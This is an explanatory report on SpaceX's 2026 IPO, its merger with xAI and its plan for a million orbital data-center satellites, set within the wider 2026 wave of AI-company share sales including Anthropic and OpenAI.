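# The 2026 SpaceX IPO and its plan for a million orbital AI data-center satellites

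## What did SpaceX file in April 2026?

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and artificial-intelligence (AI) company, had submitted draft papers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The IPO became the largest on record, and SpaceX pitched it partly on a plan to move AI computing into orbit. Two months before Bloomberg's report, SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centers. The shares began trading on Nasdaq in June 2026, and the FCC approved the satellites on 25 November.

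The first reports relied entirely on unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) cited "people familiar with the matter". Reuters' *SpaceX registers to take rocket maker public in blockbuster IPO, source says* (2026) followed the same day, citing a single source and crediting Bloomberg. Condon and Sweet (2026) cited two sources of their own in *SpaceX files initial paperwork to sell shares to the public* for the Associated Press. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg or Reuters. The draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has since become public. Its cover shows that SpaceX submitted it on 30 March, two days before the news broke on 1 April, the date often given for the filing.

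Musk founded SpaceX in March 2002 with money from the sale of PayPal, according to Reuters' *The road to SpaceX's juggernaut IPO* (2026). Its first rocket failed in 2006 and reached orbit in 2008. In December 2015 the company landed a Falcon 9 booster upright after an orbital launch, and it later began reusing boosters routinely, which cut the price of reaching space. Since 2019 it has used those rockets to build Starlink, a satellite internet network that had more than 8,900 satellites and about 8.9 million subscribers at the end of 2025. Its next rocket, the much larger Starship, had made 11 test flights by then, several of which ended in explosions. SpaceX's AI business came from xAI, a company Musk started in 2023 that makes the Grok language models and owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter.

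### How a confidential filing works

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public normally registers them with the SEC on Form S-1. Most of the form is the prospectus, where the company gives buyers information about its business, finances and risks. Anyone, including competitors, can read the form from the day it is filed, but the company can first send the SEC a confidential draft. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) extended this option from smaller firms to companies of every size. In exchange, the company must promise to publish the registration and all its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the round of meetings where executives and bankers pitch the shares to investors.

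The first draft can omit major details. Since March 2025, it has not had to name the banks that will sell the shares, as Hunton's *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities* explains. SpaceX's draft had blanks for the banks, the price, the number of shares, the exchange and the ticker symbol.

SEC staff then review the draft and send comments, and the company answers and revises. The staff check disclosure but do not judge whether the shares are a good buy. SpaceX submitted its second draft, also titled *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 7 May. It added an exchange (Nasdaq), a symbol (SPCX), five lead banks and a five-for-one share split. The first draft had credited its market data to 35 organizations by name only, among them the World Economic Forum. The second gave titles and dates, which showed that the World Economic Forum item was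 an article by the chief executive of Starcloud, a startup that wants to build data centers in space, praising such data centers. Outsiders could not tell at the time whether the SEC had asked for this detail, because the agency releases its comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

SpaceX published its S-1 on 20 May. Quartz (2026) gave 4 June, 15 days later, as the earliest likely start of formal marketing. After a road show, the SEC declares the registration effective, the company and its banks set the price, and trading usually opens the next day.

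Filing confidentially lets companies discuss the filing with the regulator in private while they watch the market. They can also delay or drop the sale without public scrutiny, according to Deloitte's *Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*. Access to the company was uneven, though. In April, SpaceX was telling prospective investors to expect briefings from its executives that month. It had invited research analysts to an analyst day on 21 April and offered them a tour of an xAI data center in Memphis on 23 April, Reuters reported. Small investors, for whom the company was considering reserving as much as 30% of the shares, had to rely on leaks.

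### What the April reports got right

The leaks did not reveal SpaceX's net loss for 2025. On 1 April Reuters repeated its January report that the company had made about $8 billion in profit that year on revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. That "profit" was very likely adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out interest, tax, depreciation and other items the company chooses to exclude. The draft already submitted to the SEC reported adjusted EBITDA of $7.8 billion on revenue of $15.5 billion for the rocket and Starlink businesses together, without xAI and X. With those two included, SpaceX had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion. The wider public learned of that loss only from the S-1 in May, which Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* summarized.

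*SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026), published by Bloomberg on 1 April, reported that SpaceX could seek a valuation above $1.75 trillion and raise as much as $75 billion, with a listing in June. Reuters gave a more cautious estimate of the amount to be raised, at more than $50 billion. Either sum would far exceed the previous IPO record, the $29 billion that the oil company Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. On 2 April, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Said to Target More Than $2 Trillion Valuation in IPO* (2026) reported a target valuation above $2 trillion.

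By 29 May SpaceX had cut that higher figure to at least $1.8 trillion after talks with advisers and investors, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to Cut IPO Value Goal to at Least $1.8 Trillion* (2026). Before the merger with xAI, a sale of existing shares had valued SpaceX at about $800 billion. The merger valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion in February, and by 2 April people were discussing more than $2 trillion, though SpaceX had published no accounts by then. These figures were asking prices, passed on by people who mostly had an interest in the sale, and the actual price came only in June.

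The rest of the April reporting was mostly accurate. SpaceX had filed a draft, the listing came in June, and the five banks that Lipschultz and Ludlow named are the five on the cover of the second draft. They also wrote that SpaceX was "considering" two classes of shares to give insiders extra votes, but SpaceX had already included this in its draft. Each Class B share carries ten votes, compared with one for each Class A share on offer, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. According to the May S-1, Musk holds 85.1% of the voting power.

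### The merger with xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, less than two months before it filed in March. Each xAI share, priced at $75.46, converted into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, priced at $526.59, so the share exchange required no cash, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to people familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk controlled both companies, so independent parties did not negotiate these prices.

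The 2026 merger was also the latest of several deals among Musk's companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, again for shares, at a value of $33 billion, and that July SpaceX committed $2 billion to xAI (TaxProf Blog, 2026). Because all three companies were under common control, SpaceX's accounts treat them as one business for earlier years too, so the 2026 merger changed the results for 2025.

Musk's stated reason was electricity. AI needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, the argument runs, and the Earth cannot supply them fast enough without harm to nature and to the people who live near the data centers. The announcement, as Fortune (2026) quoted it, called computing in space "obviously the only way to scale" over the long run. The statement, which survives nearly word for word in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, sets out what Musk called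 the basic math. Suppose that each metric ton of satellite carries 100 kilowatts of computing power. Then

1,000,000 tons per year × 100 kilowatts per ton = 100 gigawatts of new computing capacity per year.

The multiplication is right, but the difficulty is in launching a million tons a year. According to the same statement, the whole world put only about 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025, a record year for launches. A million tons is more than 300 times as much. Musk proposed launching a Starship every hour with 200 tons aboard, which would carry about 1.75 million tons a year. The version of Starship that SpaceX described in its draft is designed to carry more than 100 tons.

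Musk also estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", or by early 2029 at the latest. The draft prospectus, filed eight weeks later, includes no such date. In it, SpaceX wrote that orbital data centers "can eventually achieve a lower cost than terrestrial data centers over time", and warned that many of its newer products might never succeed. Companies tend to be more cautious in a prospectus than on a website because they can be liable to investors for misleading statements in a prospectus.

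Some industry observers told Universe Today that the merger and the satellite request might be part of a plan to raise interest in the shares. The link blogger skybrian, in *SpaceX is acquiring xAI*, shared a news report that described the merger as a sign of how much cash xAI needed. The accounts give some support to the second explanation, since the AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, more than Starlink's segment earned. But the merger could reflect both a need for cash and a sincere belief in orbital computing.

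### What an orbital data center is

On Earth, a data center is a building full of processors, with a large electricity supply and a cooling system. An orbital data center would do the same work on satellites. Each satellite would have processors, solar panels for power, and radiators that shed heat as infrared light, because space has no air or water to carry the heat away. SpaceX plans to use a very large number of separate satellites, with Starlink carrying data between them and the ground. They would mainly run inference, which means using an already trained AI model to answer people's requests.

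The satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground. Signals take little time to travel that far, and a rocket can carry more there than to higher orbits. In an ordinary low orbit, however, a satellite spends a good part of each trip in the Earth's shadow, which limits its solar power. In its draft, SpaceX therefore refers to sun-synchronous orbit, a path that runs close to the poles and turns by about one degree a day to keep pace with the Earth's motion around the Sun. A satellite in this orbit crosses any given place at the same local solar time each day. If that time is dawn or dusk, the satellite follows the line between day and night, and its panels get almost constant sunlight.

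Engineers measure the size of data centers by the power they draw, and the largest are measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. SpaceX's two data centers in Memphis totaled 0.7 gigawatts at the time of the draft. Putting one gigawatt into orbit would take 10,000 tons of satellites at Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX had launched about 7,000 tons in its entire history through 2025.

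### Timeline, January to December 2026

- 30 January: SpaceX asks the FCC for permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites.
- 2 February: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- 30 March: SpaceX submits its first confidential draft to the SEC.
- 1 April: Bloomberg, Reuters and the Associated Press report the filing.
- 7 May: SpaceX submits its second draft.
- 20 May: SpaceX publishes its S-1.
- 1 and 3 June: SpaceX files two amendments, SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
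- 5 June: SpaceX issues a summary for European buyers, SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026), which provides for up to 83,333,333 extra shares if demand exceeds the offering.
- June: The shares begin trading on Nasdaq. SpaceX shows AI1, its first published design for a data-center satellite.
- 6 July: xAI takes the name SpaceXAI, as Pulse 2.0 reported.
- 1 October: Griessel (2026), in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*, reports that computing on satellites may arrive by 2027.
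- 25 November: The FCC authorizes up to one million satellites, according to AFP's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind, and the approval is the first in the United States for a constellation of data centers in space, as David (2026), in *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation*, notes.
- 1 December: The chipmaker Nvidia unveils a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it redesigned for space together with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reports.

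## How big was the share sale, and how has the stock done?

SpaceX sold 638,888,888 shares at $135 each in June 2026, raising $86.25 billion, almost three times what Saudi Aramco raised in 2019. Buyers got just under 5% of the company and about 1% of the votes. The stock rose 19% on its first day, but by late November it was trading below $135.

### From the April targets to the price

The first April leaks put the sale at up to $75 billion and the company's value at about $1.75 trillion. SpaceX left the price and the number of shares out of the S-1 it published on 20 May, as Axios noted. On 1 June, the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still had blanks for the number of shares and the price range.

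A company and its banks usually publish a price range, collect orders during the road show, and then set a price that fits the demand. In its amendment of 3 June, SpaceX dropped the range and gave a single expected price of $135 for 555,555,555 shares. It kept some room to charge more. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, which covered small investors in seven European countries, set a maximum price of $162, or 20% higher. SpaceX warned those investors that anyone who bid less than $135 should not expect to get shares.

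SpaceX never used that room. The price in SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), which came out on 11 June, was still $135. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day. SpaceNews' *SpaceX shares rise nearly 20 in historic IPO* confirms that the company changed nothing about the terms after 3 June. The base sale was therefore

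555,555,555 shares × $135 = $74,999,999,925.

That is $75 less than $75 billion, so SpaceX very likely chose how much to raise and then calculated the number of shares to sell.

### The extra shares, and why $85.7 billion is a net figure

The banks running SpaceX's IPO could buy up to 83,333,333 more shares at the offer price within 30 days, which would bring the total to 15% more than the base sale. IPOs usually include this kind of over-allotment option, called a greenshoe.

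The option helps the banks steady the price. They first sell more shares than the company has agreed to issue, so they owe the extra shares. If the stock falls, they buy those shares on the market, which supports the price. If it rises, buying on the market would lose them money, so they use the option to buy the shares from the company at the offer price. Morgan Stanley managed this process for SpaceX.

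The stock rose, and by 15 June the banks had taken all 83,333,333 shares in their option, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX reported gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) gives the same total. But 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. In the 3 June amendment, SpaceX had given $85.7 billion as its *net* proceeds, after costs, if the banks used the whole option.

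The costs account for the gap. The banks earned $0.90 on each share of the base sale, or $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that copies the terms from the cover of the final prospectus. They earned nothing on the extra shares. SpaceX expected about $55 million of other expenses:

$86.25 billion − $0.50 billion − $0.055 billion ≈ $85.7 billion.

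Buyers paid $86.25 billion, and SpaceX received $85.7 billion to spend on AI computing, rockets and satellites. The banks' fee was about two-thirds of 1% of the base sale.

SpaceX had 13.16 billion shares after the sale, worth $1.78 trillion at $135 each. Adding the options and stock awards that Musk and employees held in the spring brings the valuation to about $1.86 trillion. Both figures are close to the first April target and well below the later one of more than $2 trillion.

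### What kind of record it is

SpaceX's base sale was more than two and a half times the size of Saudi Aramco's, which raised $29.4 billion according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Davis Polk, a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the largest IPO by both money raised and valuation at listing in *SpaceX $75 billion IPO* (2026).

SpaceX raised a record amount because its valuation was so high. It sold less than 5% of its shares, while a company worth a tenth as much would have had to sell almost half of its shares to raise the same amount. Selling such a small stake also meant that few shares were available to trade at first, which affected the price in the following months.

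### Who could buy

Davis Polk describes the SpaceX sale as the first American IPO with simultaneous public offers in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom. The British offer to small investors opened on 4 June, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). The European offer covered Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, and SpaceX capped it at 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the base sale.

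In the United States, small investors could order shares through the online brokers Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade. They bought at the same price and time as large institutions. In many IPOs, small investors can buy only once trading begins, after any first-day jump.

When SpaceX announced the closing, it did not say how many shares went to small investors and how many to institutions, so the final split is unclear. In April it was considering setting aside 30% of the shares for small investors, which would have come to about 167 million shares, worth $22.5 billion at the offer price.

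SpaceX also asked the banks to set aside up to 5% of the base sale, or 27.8 million shares worth $3.75 billion, for employees and people its executives chose, who could include business contacts, friends and family. These buyers did not have to agree to hold their shares, so they could sell on the first day, when the price was at one point 31% above what they had paid.

Index funds were likely to buy SpaceX shares soon after the listing. An index fund holds the stocks in a published index, so when a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares at almost any price. Index providers often make newly listed companies wait before adding them. Particle.news' *SpaceX Completes Record $75 Billion IPO and Lists on Nasdaq as SPCX* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, lists "fast index entry" as a source of short-term volatility, along with heavy demand from small investors and the small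 number of shares on the market. Early entry makes the funds buy when few shares are for sale, which tends to push the price up. It also means that people who save through index funds can own SpaceX shares without having decided to.

### Two classes of shares

Everyone who bought in the IPO got Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk owns almost all of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. After the sale, Class B made up 43% of SpaceX's shares but 88.4% of the votes.

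Reports put Musk's share of the votes at 79% to 85%, depending on the date they describe and the shares they include.

| Musk's share of votes | Moment | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| about 79% | before the sale | leaves out his options and 1.3 billion shares that he can vote but has not yet earned |
| 85.1% | before the sale | all the shares he can vote, plus 350 million he could get by exercising options |
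| 84.4% | after the base sale | the same, including the options |
| 82.4% | after the base sale | all the shares he can vote, without the options |
| 82.3% | after the base sale and the extra shares | all the shares he can vote, without the options |

The 79% comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), which paired it with 42% of the equity a month before SpaceX published its S-1. Both numbers match the share counts in the June amendment if one leaves out the options and the unearned shares, so that is probably how they arose. The figures of 82.4% and 82.3% are SpaceX's own. Since the banks took all the extra shares, 82.3% is the right figure for the close of the sale. It follows directly from the share counts:

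- Musk's votes: 0.85 billion Class A × 1 + 5.22 billion Class B × 10 = 53.0 billion
- All votes: 7.46 billion Class A × 1 + 5.70 billion Class B × 10 = 64.4 billion
- Musk's share: 53.0 ÷ 64.4 = 82.3%

The 1.3 billion unearned shares are part of Musk's pay. He earns one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market-value milestones and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The other 302 million depend on further market-value milestones and on data centers outside the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year, a thousand times the 100 gigawatts a year in Musk's February calculation. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry a fifth of the company's votes. He would still have about 78% of the votes without them.

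Several other rules protect Musk's position. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only a majority of Class B votes can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent. When a Class B holder sells, the shares normally convert to Class A and lose nine tenths of their votes. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. Musk's share of the votes therefore tends to rise when other Class B holders sell and to fall when he sells. His majority also makes SpaceX a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's governance requirements.

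Shareholders who object have few ways to act in court. SpaceX's bylaws let them sue directors on the company's behalf only if they together hold at least 3% of the shares, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price.

### When insiders may sell

Before an IPO, existing shareholders normally agree with the banks not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up. Without one, heavy selling by these shareholders could push the price down in the first weeks. Many lock-ups end all at once after about six months, but SpaceX set its lock-up to end in stages over more than a year.

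| Holders | Shares (approximate) | When they may sell |
|---|---|---|
| Most existing shareholders | 4.7 billion | in steps, from the results for April–June 2026 to 8 December 2026 |
| Several shareholders with a longer lock-up | 1.8 billion | in steps, from early 2027 until after the results for April–June 2027 |
| Musk | 6.4 billion, including options | all at once, 366 days after the date of the prospectus, in June 2027 |

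The releases of locked-up shares in 2026 were large compared with the IPO. Up to 20% of the shares under the six-month lock-up could be sold after SpaceX's first quarterly results as a public company. Excluding shares held by insiders with closer ties to the company, that was about 912 million shares, compared with the 639 million SpaceX had sold in the IPO. A further 10% could be released if the stock had closed at $175.50 or more, 30% above the offer price, on at least five of the ten trading days up to the results. Another 7% was released on each of five dates between 20 August and 24 October. The largest release came after the results for July to September, when shareholders could sell up to 1.3 billion more shares, about twice as many as in the IPO.

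*Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026) reports that the remaining shares are released from the lockup after the market closes on 8 December. They number between 328 million and 798 million, depending on whether the stock met the 30% condition in the summer. Goldman Sachs can also release any holder early.

Many early investors may want to keep their shares even once they are allowed to sell. But buyers know the timetable in advance and may offer less for the stock as a large release of shares approaches.

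### The share price since June

The first trade on Nasdaq was at 11:46 a.m. New York time on 12 June, at $150 a share, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Jumps in First Trades Following Record $75 Billion IPO* (2026). The price rose as high as $176.52 and closed at $160.95. More than 500 million shares changed hands, nearly as many as SpaceX had sold in the base sale, according to CNBC figures cited in The Online Citizen's *SpaceX shares surge 19% in record-breaking $75 billion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that the rise made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

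SpaceNews put the company's value at that close at about $2.1 trillion, which matches the value of the shares outstanding. Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026) put it at about $2.2 trillion, which is roughly the value with options and stock awards included.

A first-day rise benefits buyers at the seller's expense. SpaceX would have raised $16.6 billion more if it had sold the shares in its IPO at the first day's closing price. Companies often accept some of this loss because a first-day fall would look bad and anger investors they may need again.

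The stock rose another 20% on the next trading day, according to SentiSense's *SpaceX Completes Record $75B IPO, Closes Near $2.1T Valuation*, an automated market summary. That would put it at about $193. Analysts cited in the summary warned that the surge might reflect how few shares were available, and that the price could fall once the lock-ups ended.

By autumn the stock had lost its early gains. On 5 November, Morgan (2026) reported in *SPCX Sinks 17.8% as Spacex Stock Faces Spending Surge* that the shares had fallen 17.8% in a month, even though revenue and profit had improved sharply. Spending plans had also jumped. In the third quarter SpaceX had revenue of $14.6 billion, up 161% from a year earlier, and net income of $4.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Its capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centers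 and rockets, was about $19.6 billion, $5 billion more than its revenue. At that rate, the IPO money would last little more than a year. The shares fell 2.2% between 10 and 12 November.

So investors worried about spending had a good reason to sell. But existing shareholders were also becoming free to sell in large numbers during the autumn, as the analysts had warned in June. The two pressures overlapped, so the price alone cannot show how much each contributed.

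| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of the 13.16 billion shares after the IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June, offer price | $135.00 | $1.78 trillion |
| 12 June, first trade | $150.00 | $1.97 trillion |
| 12 June, day's high | $176.52 | $2.32 trillion |
| 12 June, close | $160.95 | $2.12 trillion |
| 28 October | $145.23 | $1.91 trillion |
| 27 November | $127.44 | $1.68 trillion |

The two autumn prices come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). At $127.44, the stock was 5.6% below the offer price and 21% below its first close, so everyone who had bought in the IPO and kept the shares had a paper loss. The FCC had approved the million satellites two days earlier, but this price is a poor measure of investors' reaction because American markets were closed for Thanksgiving on 26 November and EconoTimes published its figure before they reopened.

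On 7 December, El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026) put SpaceX's value at $1.9 trillion. At June's share count, that would mean a price of about $144, a 13% recovery in ten days. But the valuation may include shares that were not outstanding in June, such as employees' stock awards and the 262 million shares SpaceX had agreed to pay the telecommunications company EchoStar for radio spectrum. If so, the stock may have recovered much less.

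## How does the listing fit into the 2026 wave of AI share sales?

In April the press described SpaceX's filing as the first of three possible giant listings, ahead of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic began trading on 19 November and raised $93.5 billion, so SpaceX held the IPO record for five months. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

### Anthropic takes the record

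Both companies had filed confidentially by August, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Primack reported in *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026) that Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. It first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Strong demand let it sell 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

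The banks then took up their whole option on extra shares, as SpaceX's banks had done in June. Anthropic (2026) announced the final count on 20 November:

1,127,000,000 shares × $83 = $93.5 billion.

Existing shareholders who sold some of their stock received about $2 billion of this, and Anthropic received the rest. Anthropic raised another $26 billion at the same price through a private sale of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

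CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the IPO a record on the first day of trading because Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion. Both figures exclude the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. With those shares, SpaceX raised $86.25 billion, and Anthropic passed that total only when its own banks used their option. SpaceX still had the higher valuation at listing.

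Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that it closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price. Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the end of the day.

### OpenAI waits

In late June, reports emerged that OpenAI might delay its IPO to 2027 because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Altman said in a September interview that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*,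 2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

OpenAI has also had trouble raising money privately. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that by the end of October it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after some investors reduced their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks.

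*OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the round was still open on 4 December. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, and the company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that near-term revenue now mattered more than the number of weekly users, because a public company's business figures get closer scrutiny.

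### How big the wave is

American exchanges hosted 106 IPOs in 2026 up to 19 November. These raised $222.6 billion, with $201.8 billion on Nasdaq and $20.8 billion on the New York Stock Exchange, according to Dealogic data that EconoTimes relayed from Reuters. SpaceX and Anthropic account for about three quarters of the money.

Even before Anthropic's sale, listings in 2026 had raised more than in any other year of the decade, including the boom year of 2021, according to Stenlund's *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko* (2026), a Swedish article based partly on Financial Times data. Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026) cites a study by the accounting firm PwC, which found that IPOs worldwide had raised $227.3 billion by early October, the most since 2021.

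Companies that were already public also sold shares. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion, almost as much as SpaceX. IPOs and other share sales in the United States had raised $251 billion by 26 June, a record for a first half, according to Bloomberg data cited by 杨 (2026) in *SpaceX领衔，美国上半年股票发售额达2510亿美元，创历史新高*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. By then, eleven American companies, including the AI chip designer Cerebras, had each raised more than $1 billion in an IPO.

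| Company | Listed (2026) | Raised in the IPO | Value at the offer price | Later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | May | $6.38 billion | — | close to the offer price in late June |
| SpaceX | 12 June | $86.25 billion | $1.78 trillion | 5.6% below the offer price on 27 November ($1.68 trillion) |
| Anthropic | 19 November | $93.5 billion | $1.5 trillion | 17% above the offer price at the first close (about $1.75 trillion) |

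### Why AI companies turned to the public

AI companies need outside money because their revenue, though growing fast, is not keeping up with their spending, as Primack put it. Much of that spending goes to data centers and their chips. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The $518 billion in that headline equals more than eleven years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

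Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Is Anthropic the IPO market’s last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026). A net loss can include non-cash accounting charges, so Anthropic did not necessarily spend $80.7 billion more than it took in. The company acknowledged that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026).

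Private investors can supply enormous sums, but perhaps not repeatedly. In March, OpenAI obtained $122 billion in private commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). That is slightly more than the $119.5 billion Anthropic raised from its IPO and private placement combined. Yet by autumn OpenAI was struggling to find $20 billion. Relatively few funds and companies can invest billions in shares that are hard to resell. A public sale also reaches pension funds, index funds and small investors, who can sell whenever the market is open.

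Anthropic's experience partly supports this explanation. In May it raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion, and six months later public investors valued it 55% higher. But Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter, so investors may have held back from OpenAI because of its results, and a public sale would not necessarily have gone better.

The first company to list can sell to investors who have not yet bought all the AI shares they want, and it need not set its price against a rival's falling stock. SpaceX sold before the autumn sell-off, and it keeps that money whatever happens to its share price now. Still, Anthropic listed five months later, in a much weaker market, and raised more. Kanchwala reported that Friar had told OpenAI's staff not to worry about Anthropic's timetable because their company was "running its own race".

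### Did the giant sales drain the market?

Many investors raise cash for new shares by selling stocks they already own, so several giant IPOs in one year could push down the prices of other stocks. Index funds add to the effect by selling a little of their other holdings to buy shares in a large newly listed company.

The threat to the market looks much larger when measured by the companies' total value than by the shares they sold. On 1 June Wallstreetcn ran a headline, linked in 杨's article, about a $4 trillion IPO shock. That figure is probably the combined value of the companies expected to list. SpaceX and Anthropic sold about $180 billion of shares to the public, in a stock market worth tens of trillions. More shares can be sold over time as lock-ups expire.

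There was little sign of a drain in the first two weeks after SpaceX's debut. By 26 June the year's newly listed American companies had returned almost 16% on average, weighted by size, about twice as much as the S&P 500. AI stocks then slipped, partly because of news that OpenAI might postpone its IPO. Investors seem to have taken this as a bad sign for AI valuations. If they had mainly feared too many new shares, the news should have reassured them.

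Events in the autumn fit the worry better. Oura, which makes smart rings, shelved its IPO in September hours before setting a price, and in October the space company Gravitics cut the size of its offering by 60%, as Chittum reported. By mid-November the ten largest American IPOs of 2026 had fallen 20.5% on average from their offer prices, according to Stenlund. In each of the four previous years, investors who bought the ten largest IPOs had a profit by the end of the year, even in 2022, when the S&P 500 fell 19.4%.

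Other IPOs raised very little during those months. Chittum put the first-half total at roughly $137 billion, citing the SEC. Subtracting that and Anthropic's base sale from the $222.6 billion raised by 19 November leaves only about $4 billion for every other IPO since the end of June. The SEC and Dealogic may count different deals, so the real figure could be much higher, but it would still be small compared with the first half.

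Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said in November that smaller companies were moving their IPOs into early 2027 so that investors had time to absorb Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes. Jay Ritter, who directs the University of Florida's IPO Initiative, told Chittum that some companies withdrew because they would not accept a lower valuation. "It's a question of price," he said. The two accounts are compatible, because a giant sale that takes up investors' money also lowers the price that smaller companies can get.

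It is harder to show that the sales pulled down stocks in general. American indexes hit seven-month lows on the day Anthropic began trading, below their level when SpaceX listed in June. But chip stocks had already been falling on doubts that AI infrastructure would earn enough to justify its cost, and some traders had begun to prepare for higher interest rates in June. Anthropic also increased both the size and the price of its offering in that market, which would be strange if buyers had run out of money. The giant IPOs probably crowded out smaller ones but may have done only modest damage to the rest of the market.

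### Is the wave a bubble?

In June, Bank of America thought the bubble was close to a historic extreme, while Goldman Sachs thought the market could absorb the IPOs without trouble. Wallstreetcn contrasted the two views in a 1 June headline.

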